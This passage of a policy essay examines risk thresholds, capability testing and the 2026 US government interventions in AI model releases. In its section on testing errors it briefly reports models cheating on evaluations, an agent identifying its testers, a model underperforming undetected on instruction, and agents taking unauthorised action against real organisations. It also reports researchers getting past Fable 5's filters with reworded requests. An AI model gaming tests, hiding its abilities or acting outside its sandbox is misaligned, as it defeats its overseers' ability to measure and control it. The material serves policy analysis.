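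The power-grid example shows why a limit is useful even to a government that cares about benefits. Without safeguards, the model adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, each causing $10 billion in damage, so the expected damage is $200 million a year. If the model is worth $500 million a year to the public, a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours releasing it without safeguards, but the limit of 0.02 forbids this. With safeguards, the expected damage falls to $40 million a year.

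Under a British-style rule, the developer might have to reduce the risk further even after meeting the limit. Suppose another filter would halve the remaining increase in risk, preventing $20 million in expected damage a year. The developer would have to install the filter if it cost $20 million, and probably if it cost $30 million, but could refuse if it cost $500 million.

Averages like these treat a $10 billion disaster once in 250 years as equal to a loss of $40 million every year. Many people would consider the disaster worse, because a society can absorb small losses more easily than a collapse. Dutch nuclear regulators give extra weight to large accidents. They accept a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000, so an accident with 100 times as many deaths must be 10,000 times less likely.

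Measuring the benefits of AI may be harder still. Shipping regulators used figures from aviation to work out how much economic benefit should justify the risk of one death, and they measured that benefit by airlines' revenue. But revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. American nuclear regulators compared reactors with other ways of making electricity, and their advisers estimated in 1980 that a coal plant's pollution killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Frontier AI has no equally obvious alternative that provides the same benefits.

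Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangerous technologies when the uncertainty is this large. They describe another method, used in planning for climate change, which tests each option against many possible futures. A regulator could test each release option against the three rows of the table above. General release with safeguards works well if criminals make one or ten attempts a year and badly if they make 100. A limited release to vetted defenders might be acceptable in all three cases, which would be a good reason to start with it.

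### Who may choose the acceptable risk

In 1980, advisers to the American nuclear regulator treated the choice of safety criteria as mainly a social and political task. For AI, Koessler and colleagues would ideally leave that choice to regulators, who they think have better incentives than companies.

The 166 experts who took part in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* in 2024 generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. That is compatible with a government making the final decision, as long as it consults others and explains its choice. The nuclear goals came out of such a process, which included competing proposals from industry, public comments and a two-year trial. The process took seven years from the advisory committee's first recommendation in 1979, which would be far too long for AI.

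In the United States, Congress could choose a number itself or leave the choice to an agency. It left the choice to an agency for nuclear power in 1954, when it required "adequate protection" of the public without defining the term. An AI agency would probably need clearer instructions, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. California's law and Anthropic's draft bill do not set a complete risk threshold, because they define a catastrophe but do not say what yearly probability of one is acceptable.

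A single number also may not show who bears the risk. American rules for liquefied natural gas plants set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people cannot easily evacuate. An AI regulator could similarly set a lower limit for attacks on hospitals than for attacks on banks, even if both would cause the same financial loss.

Officials would be uncomfortable choosing a number in public, since they would have to defend a policy that accepts some chance of mass death. But companies already accept such a chance whenever they release a powerful model, and they don't tell the public how high a risk would stop them.

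### False precision

The main objection to risk thresholds is that the numbers look far more exact than they are. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives an example from nuclear power. Two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, have the same design and the same owner. Engineers originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. Recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two. If estimates for two nearly identical reactors can differ that much, a figure of 0.014 for an AI model deserves little trust.

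Estimates of AI risk are even more fragile. Modellers usually divide an attack into steps and estimate the chance of success at each. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 25% chance at each one, the chance of completing all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If an AI model is estimated to raise the chance at each step to 31%, the overall chance almost triples. If the true figure is 35%, it rises more than fivefold. A trial with 100 people in each group could easily miss the difference between 31% and 35%. Errors at different steps may not cancel out, because a model that is better than expected at one step is likely to be better than expected at the others.

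Jackson and colleagues described the state of this work in September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts. In one method, researchers choose typical attacks, estimate how often these succeed without AI, and ask experts how a model's test scores would change the chance of success at each step. They then run many simulations to estimate the range of possible damage. Another method uses a network of linked causes, including defences, to estimate whether the risk has crossed a threshold. Some researchers have tried using language models in place of scarce human experts, which costs little but means relying on the kind of system whose danger they are trying to measure.

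The results of both methods are hard to check. A modeller can compare predictions about floods with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. Many estimates are probably too low, because researchers can model only some of the ways a disaster could occur. Developers also have a reason to choose assumptions that keep their estimates under a limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each part of the estimate to a different outside assessor, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate. One assessor might judge how a terrorist would obtain a virus, and another how the terrorist would release it.

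The reply to the objection is that the uncertainty remains even when no one uses numbers. An executive who calls a risk "low" is also making an estimate, and outsiders cannot tell whether "low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. The EU's code of practice accepts a verbal rating such as "moderate", so two developers can give the same rating to very different risks. With a calculation, a critic can at least find the assumption that most affects the result, such as the number of attempts in the power-grid example, and ask for better evidence. Rough models can also be useful for comparing safeguards, because two models may produce different estimates of the damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent more of it.

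This reply is a convincing argument for making estimates, but a less convincing one for using them to decide whether to release a model. Suppose experts in the power-grid example think criminals make between 3 and 30 attempts a year, with 10 as their best guess. The risk with safeguards then lies between 0.0042 and 0.042, and the model passes on the best guess but not on the high one. American nuclear regulators use average estimates for their safety goals, whereas Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing an AI threshold may require cautious, upper-bound estimates. Using upper bounds is safer, but it could block almost every powerful model when the experts are very unsure.

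A government could avoid that choice for now by following the nuclear regulator's 1990 decision. It would publish a risk limit and use it to judge whether its capability thresholds and safeguard requirements were strict enough, but it would base each release decision on tests of the model and its safeguards. Records of attempted attacks and near misses would gradually improve the risk estimates. If independent teams began to reach similar estimates for the same model, the government could give them more weight.

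## Whether tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold

A rule based on tests treats developers equally only if two competent testers would reach the same verdict on the same model. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular both measured GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, and their scores look very different. At AISI, the model took over the hardest simulated network in every run it completed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. If a law had set the threshold at solving half of a tester's hardest tasks, Astra would have crossed it at AISI and stayed below it at Irregular.

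Neither tester necessarily made a mistake. Irregular asked Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, while AISI asked it to take over a simulated company. Both found it much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 17% of Irregular's Hard challenges. Testers can therefore agree about which of two models is more dangerous and still disagree about whether either is too dangerous. Difficulty ratings don't help much, because Astra did worse on Irregular's Medium challenges (30%) than on its Hard ones. A law could require everybody to use the same test, but that test would still have errors.

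### The British test of GPT-6.2 Astra

A cyber range is a simulated network that testers build for a model to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten.

AISI then built harder ranges. It announced the results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had planted weak points for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber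 Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

No human helped the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

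Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that limit the result. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than the testers intended.

Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring what the model can do, but it makes the result almost no evidence about the version on sale to the public. The lack of defenders matters more for judging the danger, because a typical run lasted 15 hours and a good security team might have noticed the intruder in that time. The setup error is the hardest of the three to weigh, because only new runs without it could show how much the extra access helped.

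All 23 successful runs also took place on the same network. Repeating the attack shows how reliably a model can beat that network, but not how many others it could beat. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and these runs tested only one network. Zero Energy is very good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-built company network that nobody is defending, but weaker evidence about power companies or banks in general.

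### How chance affects a verdict

Suppose a law forbids general release of any model that succeeds in at least 50% of attempts on a standard network, and a new model succeeds in 4 of 10. If x is the share of successes and n the number of attempts, a common formula for the 95% interval is

[x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When a model succeeds in 4 of 10 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate is about 17% to 69%. If the threshold falls within that range, the test has not shown which side of it the model is on.

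Two careful testers could easily disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the threshold is a 50% success rate and the model's true rate is 40%, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 37% chance of seeing at least five successes and wrongly reporting that the model has crossed it. Two testers working separately would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. With 100 attempts each, they would disagree only about 5% of the time.

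Results from The Last Ones show how easy it is to read too much into ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times, compared with 3 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally skilled, a gap that large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version probably was better, but the best evidence is that it finished a second range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished that range.

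Sampling error is fairly cheap to reduce in cyber tests. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $17,000. AISI has also released a tool that continues testing only where the results are still uncertain. A model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 needs no more runs, since the interval for its success rate starts at about 76%.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

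In biology, people make the attempts, so large samples are much harder to get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory with no protocols.

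A randomized trial gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, although chance could explain that gap too. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the models may have helped people get further without helping many of them finish.

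So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

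The same data would lead to different verdicts under different laws. The effect on the core tasks lies between a fall of about 10 percentage points and a rise of about 7, so these models would not cross a threshold of a 15-point rise. If the threshold were a doubling of a novice's chance of success, the trial could not show whether the models had crossed it. When almost everybody fails, even tripling the success rate may add only a few percentage points, so a law for rare but catastrophic acts should probably use the ratio.

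The trial does not settle how dangerous current models are. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A model that makes fewer of those mistakes could help people where these participants got stuck. Many participants also used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

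The work in the trial was easier in some ways than a real attacker's would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. A real attack could therefore be harder than the success rates suggest, but these differences don't show how much a 2026 model would help.

The trial's slowness is the larger problem for a regulator. The last session took place in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, the companies had replaced most of the models tested. A law requiring such a trial before every release would delay each model by months. The law could instead accept the latest published trial, but regulators would then be judging new models by the failures of old ones.

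### Errors that larger samples do not fix

Testers can underestimate a model by stopping it too soon. Most tests limit the computation an AI agent may use, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit changed both the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress. In February, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but AISI let models use up to 100 million on The Last Ones. Two testers using different limits could honestly report different abilities for the same model, so a common threshold has to specify the limit.

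A score can also be too high because the model cheated by exploiting a fault in the test. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But finding shortcuts is also part of hacking, so one tester may count a run as a success while another throws it out. The rules for counting such runs need to be the same everywhere, and someone has to read the records of what the model did.

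A model that recognises a test could hide its abilities. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. The incident shows that testers cannot assume a model is unaware of them, though it does not show that models deliberately fail tests. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to.

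More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise, but they can be dangerous. During a routine AISI cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened the security of its test environments. Testers therefore have to balance making a test realistic against keeping the model isolated from the outside world.

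Tests also become too easy. Eight months passed between the first success on The Last Ones and perfect scores on Zero Energy. Both Astra models beat the new range when AISI first tested them, so after five months of work AISI again needs a harder one. A test that every new model passes can still show that they have all crossed a threshold at or below its level, but not how far above the threshold they are, which matters if the law forbids release altogether at a higher threshold.

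Finally, people add tools to a model after its release. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, and caution that their trial does not cover models with such additions. Safeguards can also weaken after release. In February, AISI published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In October, it found that removing dangerous data from the training of open-weight protein models worked well, but might not survive further training by a user. A verdict on a model should therefore expire after a set time, and the regulator should be able to order new tests when a new tool or jailbreak appears. For a model with open weights, however, the regulator could use the results only to warn people to prepare.

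### The costs of a wrong verdict

Since some doubt will remain after any test, a regulator has to decide how much doubt should block a release. Let q be the probability that the model is too dangerous, H the harm from wrongly releasing it and B the loss from wrongly blocking it. Blocking costs less on average when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × B, which means when

q > B ÷ (B + H).

Suppose, using invented figures, that blocking a harmless model for six months costs the public $200 million, and that publishing the weights of a dangerous one causes $10 billion in damage. The regulator should then block publication if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model after the first attacks, which it could not do with published weights. The damage might then be only $1 billion, and the cutoff would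 rise to about 17%. A regulator who thought there was a 10% chance of danger would therefore allow the hosted model but forbid publication of its weights.

Wrongly blocking a model can also lead to deaths, for example by delaying a medicine or leaving a hospital without a tool to find its weak points. Limited release reduces that harm, because approved defenders and researchers can use the model while testing continues. A regulator who can choose limited release should therefore refuse general release on weaker evidence of danger than one who can only allow or ban a model.

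If a wrong release could cause $10 trillion in damage, the limit in the example falls to 0.002%, and no test described here could reduce the doubt that far. The regulator would have to block every powerful model or accept a risk above the limit. Officials may also lean too far towards blocking, because the victims of a dangerous product are usually easier to identify than the people who would have benefited from a delayed one. Critics have made this complaint about drug regulators for decades.

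While it was still uncertain whether Astra would be rated Critical, OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and security to suit a model at that level. A law could sensibly require more protection after an inconclusive result like this. But "we cannot rule it out" would be too little evidence for a permanent ban, because a tester could say it about almost any strong model.

### Safety cases

A regulator could instead require a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Since 1992, operators have had to explain how they control the major hazards on each installation, and the regulator must accept the explanation before the installation can operate.

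A safety case starts with one main claim, such as "general release of this model will not give criminals a practical way to take over a power company's network". The developer divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. In the simplest version, called an inability argument, the developer argues that the model is not skilled enough to do the harm. AISI published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks in 2024, but OpenAI could hardly use it for GPT-6.2 Astra after Zero Energy.

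OpenAI would have to argue from its safeguards instead, and AISI published an example of such an argument in 2025. OpenAI might claim that its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, that skilled outsiders with enough time and money could not get around them, and that it would find and close any new gap before criminals could do much with it. A reviewer would look for the weakest claim. For instance, if OpenAI had not tested its filters against AISI's automated jailbreaking method, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt that skilled outsiders could not get around them.

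Safety cases handle imperfect tests better than a fixed score does. A developer that relied on the novice trial in a safety case would have to explain why a result from mid-2025 applied to its new model, and why a trial with so little chance of finding an effect was reassuring. Under a rule that required only "no significant difference", the same trial would count in the developer's favour, and a smaller and worse trial would have been even more likely to produce that result.

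But the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so it can use a safety case to defend a decision it has already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. An official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. An AI company that has sold several models without a disaster could make the same assumption about the next one.

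Reviewers may also disagree more easily about an argument than about a score, as the June dispute over Fable 5's safeguards suggests. They have no settled standard to use. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus even on what counts as the "state of the art" risk modelling that the EU's code of practice calls for.

A government could make safety cases more uniform by setting the main claim and the acceptable level of risk itself, giving every case to the same reviewers and publishing their reasons. It could also keep a common test score as the trigger for requiring a safety case, so that any model that beat a network like Zero Energy, even once, would need an accepted one before general release. Tests suit this purpose because a success proves that a model has a dangerous skill. Since a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, a developer whose model failed the test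 should still have to show how hard they had tried.

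## What happened when the US government intervened in releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Officials had no published threshold for either decision, and nobody had settled how to test such models or judge their safeguards. Supporters of a uniform rule can cite the episode because, under such a rule, companies would have known what standard they had to meet, but others can cite it as a reason not to give governments this power at all.

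### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber skills of AI models. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting several other officials. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, pointed out that the order could have given the decision to a civilian body such as the standards agency NIST.

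The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" for early access. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so if they then had it to themselves for another month, general release could come about two months after the government first got access. An unsigned draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, while some in the industry wanted 14.

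One clause says that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described this as the end of plans for an FDA for AI, but said the classified benchmark could still become the basis of a mandatory system. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute anyway.

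The clause protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only its own section, and another part of the order preserves all the powers agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence under export law.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

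Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to everyone with strong filters and Mythos 5 to a restricted group. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

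The letter did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix whatever was wrong.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to word requests that got past Fable's filters, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

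The two sides disagreed about how serious this was, as Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explained in the Lawfare essay *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as a narrow trick that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

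Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do the same. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but Lutnick's letter contained no evidence against them. If the results are right, the shutdown did almost nothing to keep these capabilities from attackers.

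A better argument for the government's caution is that Fable's filters were the only barrier between the public and the hacking skills of Mythos 5, so a small gap in them could have been an early sign of a larger one. Anthropic replied that the bypass method reached only routine defensive work. It also warned that withdrawing a model over every narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is slightly overstated, since Anthropic fixed this bypass within three weeks. But the company also thinks every safeguard in the industry has similar gaps, and if so, a model withdrawn for each one would rarely be available.

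### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter credited the company with "significant progress" and with a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The model with fewer safeguards returned before the one with more, which made some sense because the government knew who would be using Mythos.

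Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for a product reaching the wrong people. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not learn from either phrase what standard its own model would have to meet.

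According to Anthropic's account of the settlement, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It promised officials early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to help government testers, provide computing power for their work and warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks.

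The dispute gave the government better access to future models, which could be useful. It also harmed defenders. The restricted group lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, even though the June order had told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. The old filters were also probably not bad enough to justify the shutdown. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the department, whose head of export controls later named CAISI when Congress asked who had assessed the risk.

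### Whether export law covered the models

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model and found the legal theory at least plausible.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical. The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national. The essay also questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user receives answers but not the model's weights. Cloud computing works in much the same way, and Commerce has treated it as a service outside the rules. The department's best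 reply is that a rival could use the answers for distillation.

The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. He said such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the June order. After that answer, a developer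 could hardly treat the framework as optional, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise called it voluntary in name only.

### OpenAI's twenty approved customers

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

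OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials approved customers one by one, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found their criteria unclear. OpenAI said this was not how it preferred to release models, and The Free Press Journal reported that the company did not want such previews to become standard.

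Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July, the day the administration lifted the restrictions, that CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The model's general release followed the next day, 13 days after its limited release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

This was a much better procedure than the one Anthropic went through. Officials had been seeing the model for a month, nobody lost a product they already relied on, and the delay was short. However, OpenAI had no published standard for which test result would end the restrictions, and a company outside the first 20 could not know what would have qualified it.

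### The unpublished framework

The executive order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August. Two days later the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials showed companies the final version at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it.

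Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that date reports, citing people briefed on the meeting, that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September one source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition was basically officials telling companies "you know what I mean". No numerical threshold is public, and the order lets officials share the classified threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

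Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the test tasks could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. But a government can publish the threshold without publishing the tasks. For example, it could announce that it will review any model that takes control of three of ten defended networks, while keeping the networks' design classified. Competitors could then see that the same rule applied to all of them.

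During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of its users, and fewer employees would have access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, which gives testers a model similar to the one the public will get but leaves the developer little time to change it. The framework does not cover open-weight models, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include them.

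Smaller developers worried that a secret framework would favour the companies that had helped to shape it, according to Fortune (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition from the left and right that wanted the government to publish the framework. The White House had still not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what remained unknown. The public was also losing a source of evidence about individual models. Officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

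The public does not know which later models, if any, went through the framework. GPT-6 Astra seems an obvious candidate, because OpenAI gave it the company's highest cyber rating and released it a month after the White House finished the framework. But without a public record, outsiders cannot tell whether the government reviewed it, what the testers found, or whether they would have treated an Anthropic model the same way.

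### Arbitrary or political

The government's actions in June fit the charge of arbitrariness very well. Lutnick restricted Fable without giving reasons, while other models that could apparently find the same flaws stayed on sale. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber skills. The government also chose OpenAI's early customers by unclear criteria, then wrote a framework without defining its main terms.

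A uniform rule would have made the Fable decision much harder to defend. If the rule had banned any model that could write the demonstration in Amazon's report, it would also have taken GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 off the market, and officials would quickly have seen that the threshold was too low. If the rule had covered only skills that other models lacked, Fable would probably have stayed on sale. Either rule would have treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

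The charge of political misuse rests mainly on the government's history with Anthropic. The Pentagon had cut ties with the company earlier in the year, and the government had tried to label it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was still fighting in court in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls and wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right. On 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A federal judge found that a government action against an AI company was probably illegal retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*.

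The government also had its own interests as a customer. In the spring the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. One of its concerns was whether the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

Other facts make a campaign to punish Anthropic less likely. The government also restricted GPT-5.6, and it lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. The report that prompted the letter came from one of Anthropic's investors. The government threatened Anthropic with penalties but sent OpenAI a request, but GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, and if Sacks is right, Anthropic had already refused a request. Hegseth's post shows that he welcomed the decision, not that he caused it. The Pentagon's ban restricts what the department itself uses and does not stop a release.

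The evidence that the decisions were arbitrary is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they were political. Political abuse remains a concern whatever anyone's motives were in June, because when officials give no criteria or reasons, Congress and the courts can't easily tell whether a decision was based on security or motivated by a grudge. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Such a company has a reason not to criticise the president while its next model is under review. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had warned before the June order that any "regulatory choke point" would become a tool of political power for a later administration.

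The institute preferred a voluntary arrangement, with no new law, in which developers would share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The executive order set up something close to this, and Kessler made clear what could happen to a company that declined. The government already has a release power under the 2018 export law that Commerce relied on. Defeating a new licensing bill would leave that power in place, so opponents of release powers would also need Congress to narrow the export law.

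Supporters of a uniform rule have a similar problem. If Congress passed a clear release threshold but left the export law alone, a developer whose model passed the official test could still receive a private letter three days later. To prevent this, the new law would need to make its own procedure the only way to block a release on safety grounds, perhaps with a short exception for emergencies.

### Protections against misuse

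People on both sides want many of the same protections. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism days before the letter arrived, and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and define a process.

The most detailed list came from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, in a letter to Lutnick published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) on 18 June. They asked what criteria Commerce had used, whether it had evaluated every model against the same standard, and who had prepared the evidence. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen that evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, how long a decision on restoring access would take, and who would make it. The table lists possible duties based on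 these concerns. The remedies in the right-hand column, including their numbers, are illustrative.

| Protection | What happened in 2026 | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The NSA's threshold is classified, and the framework leaves its main terms undefined. | A public threshold that applies to every developer, with secret test tasks |
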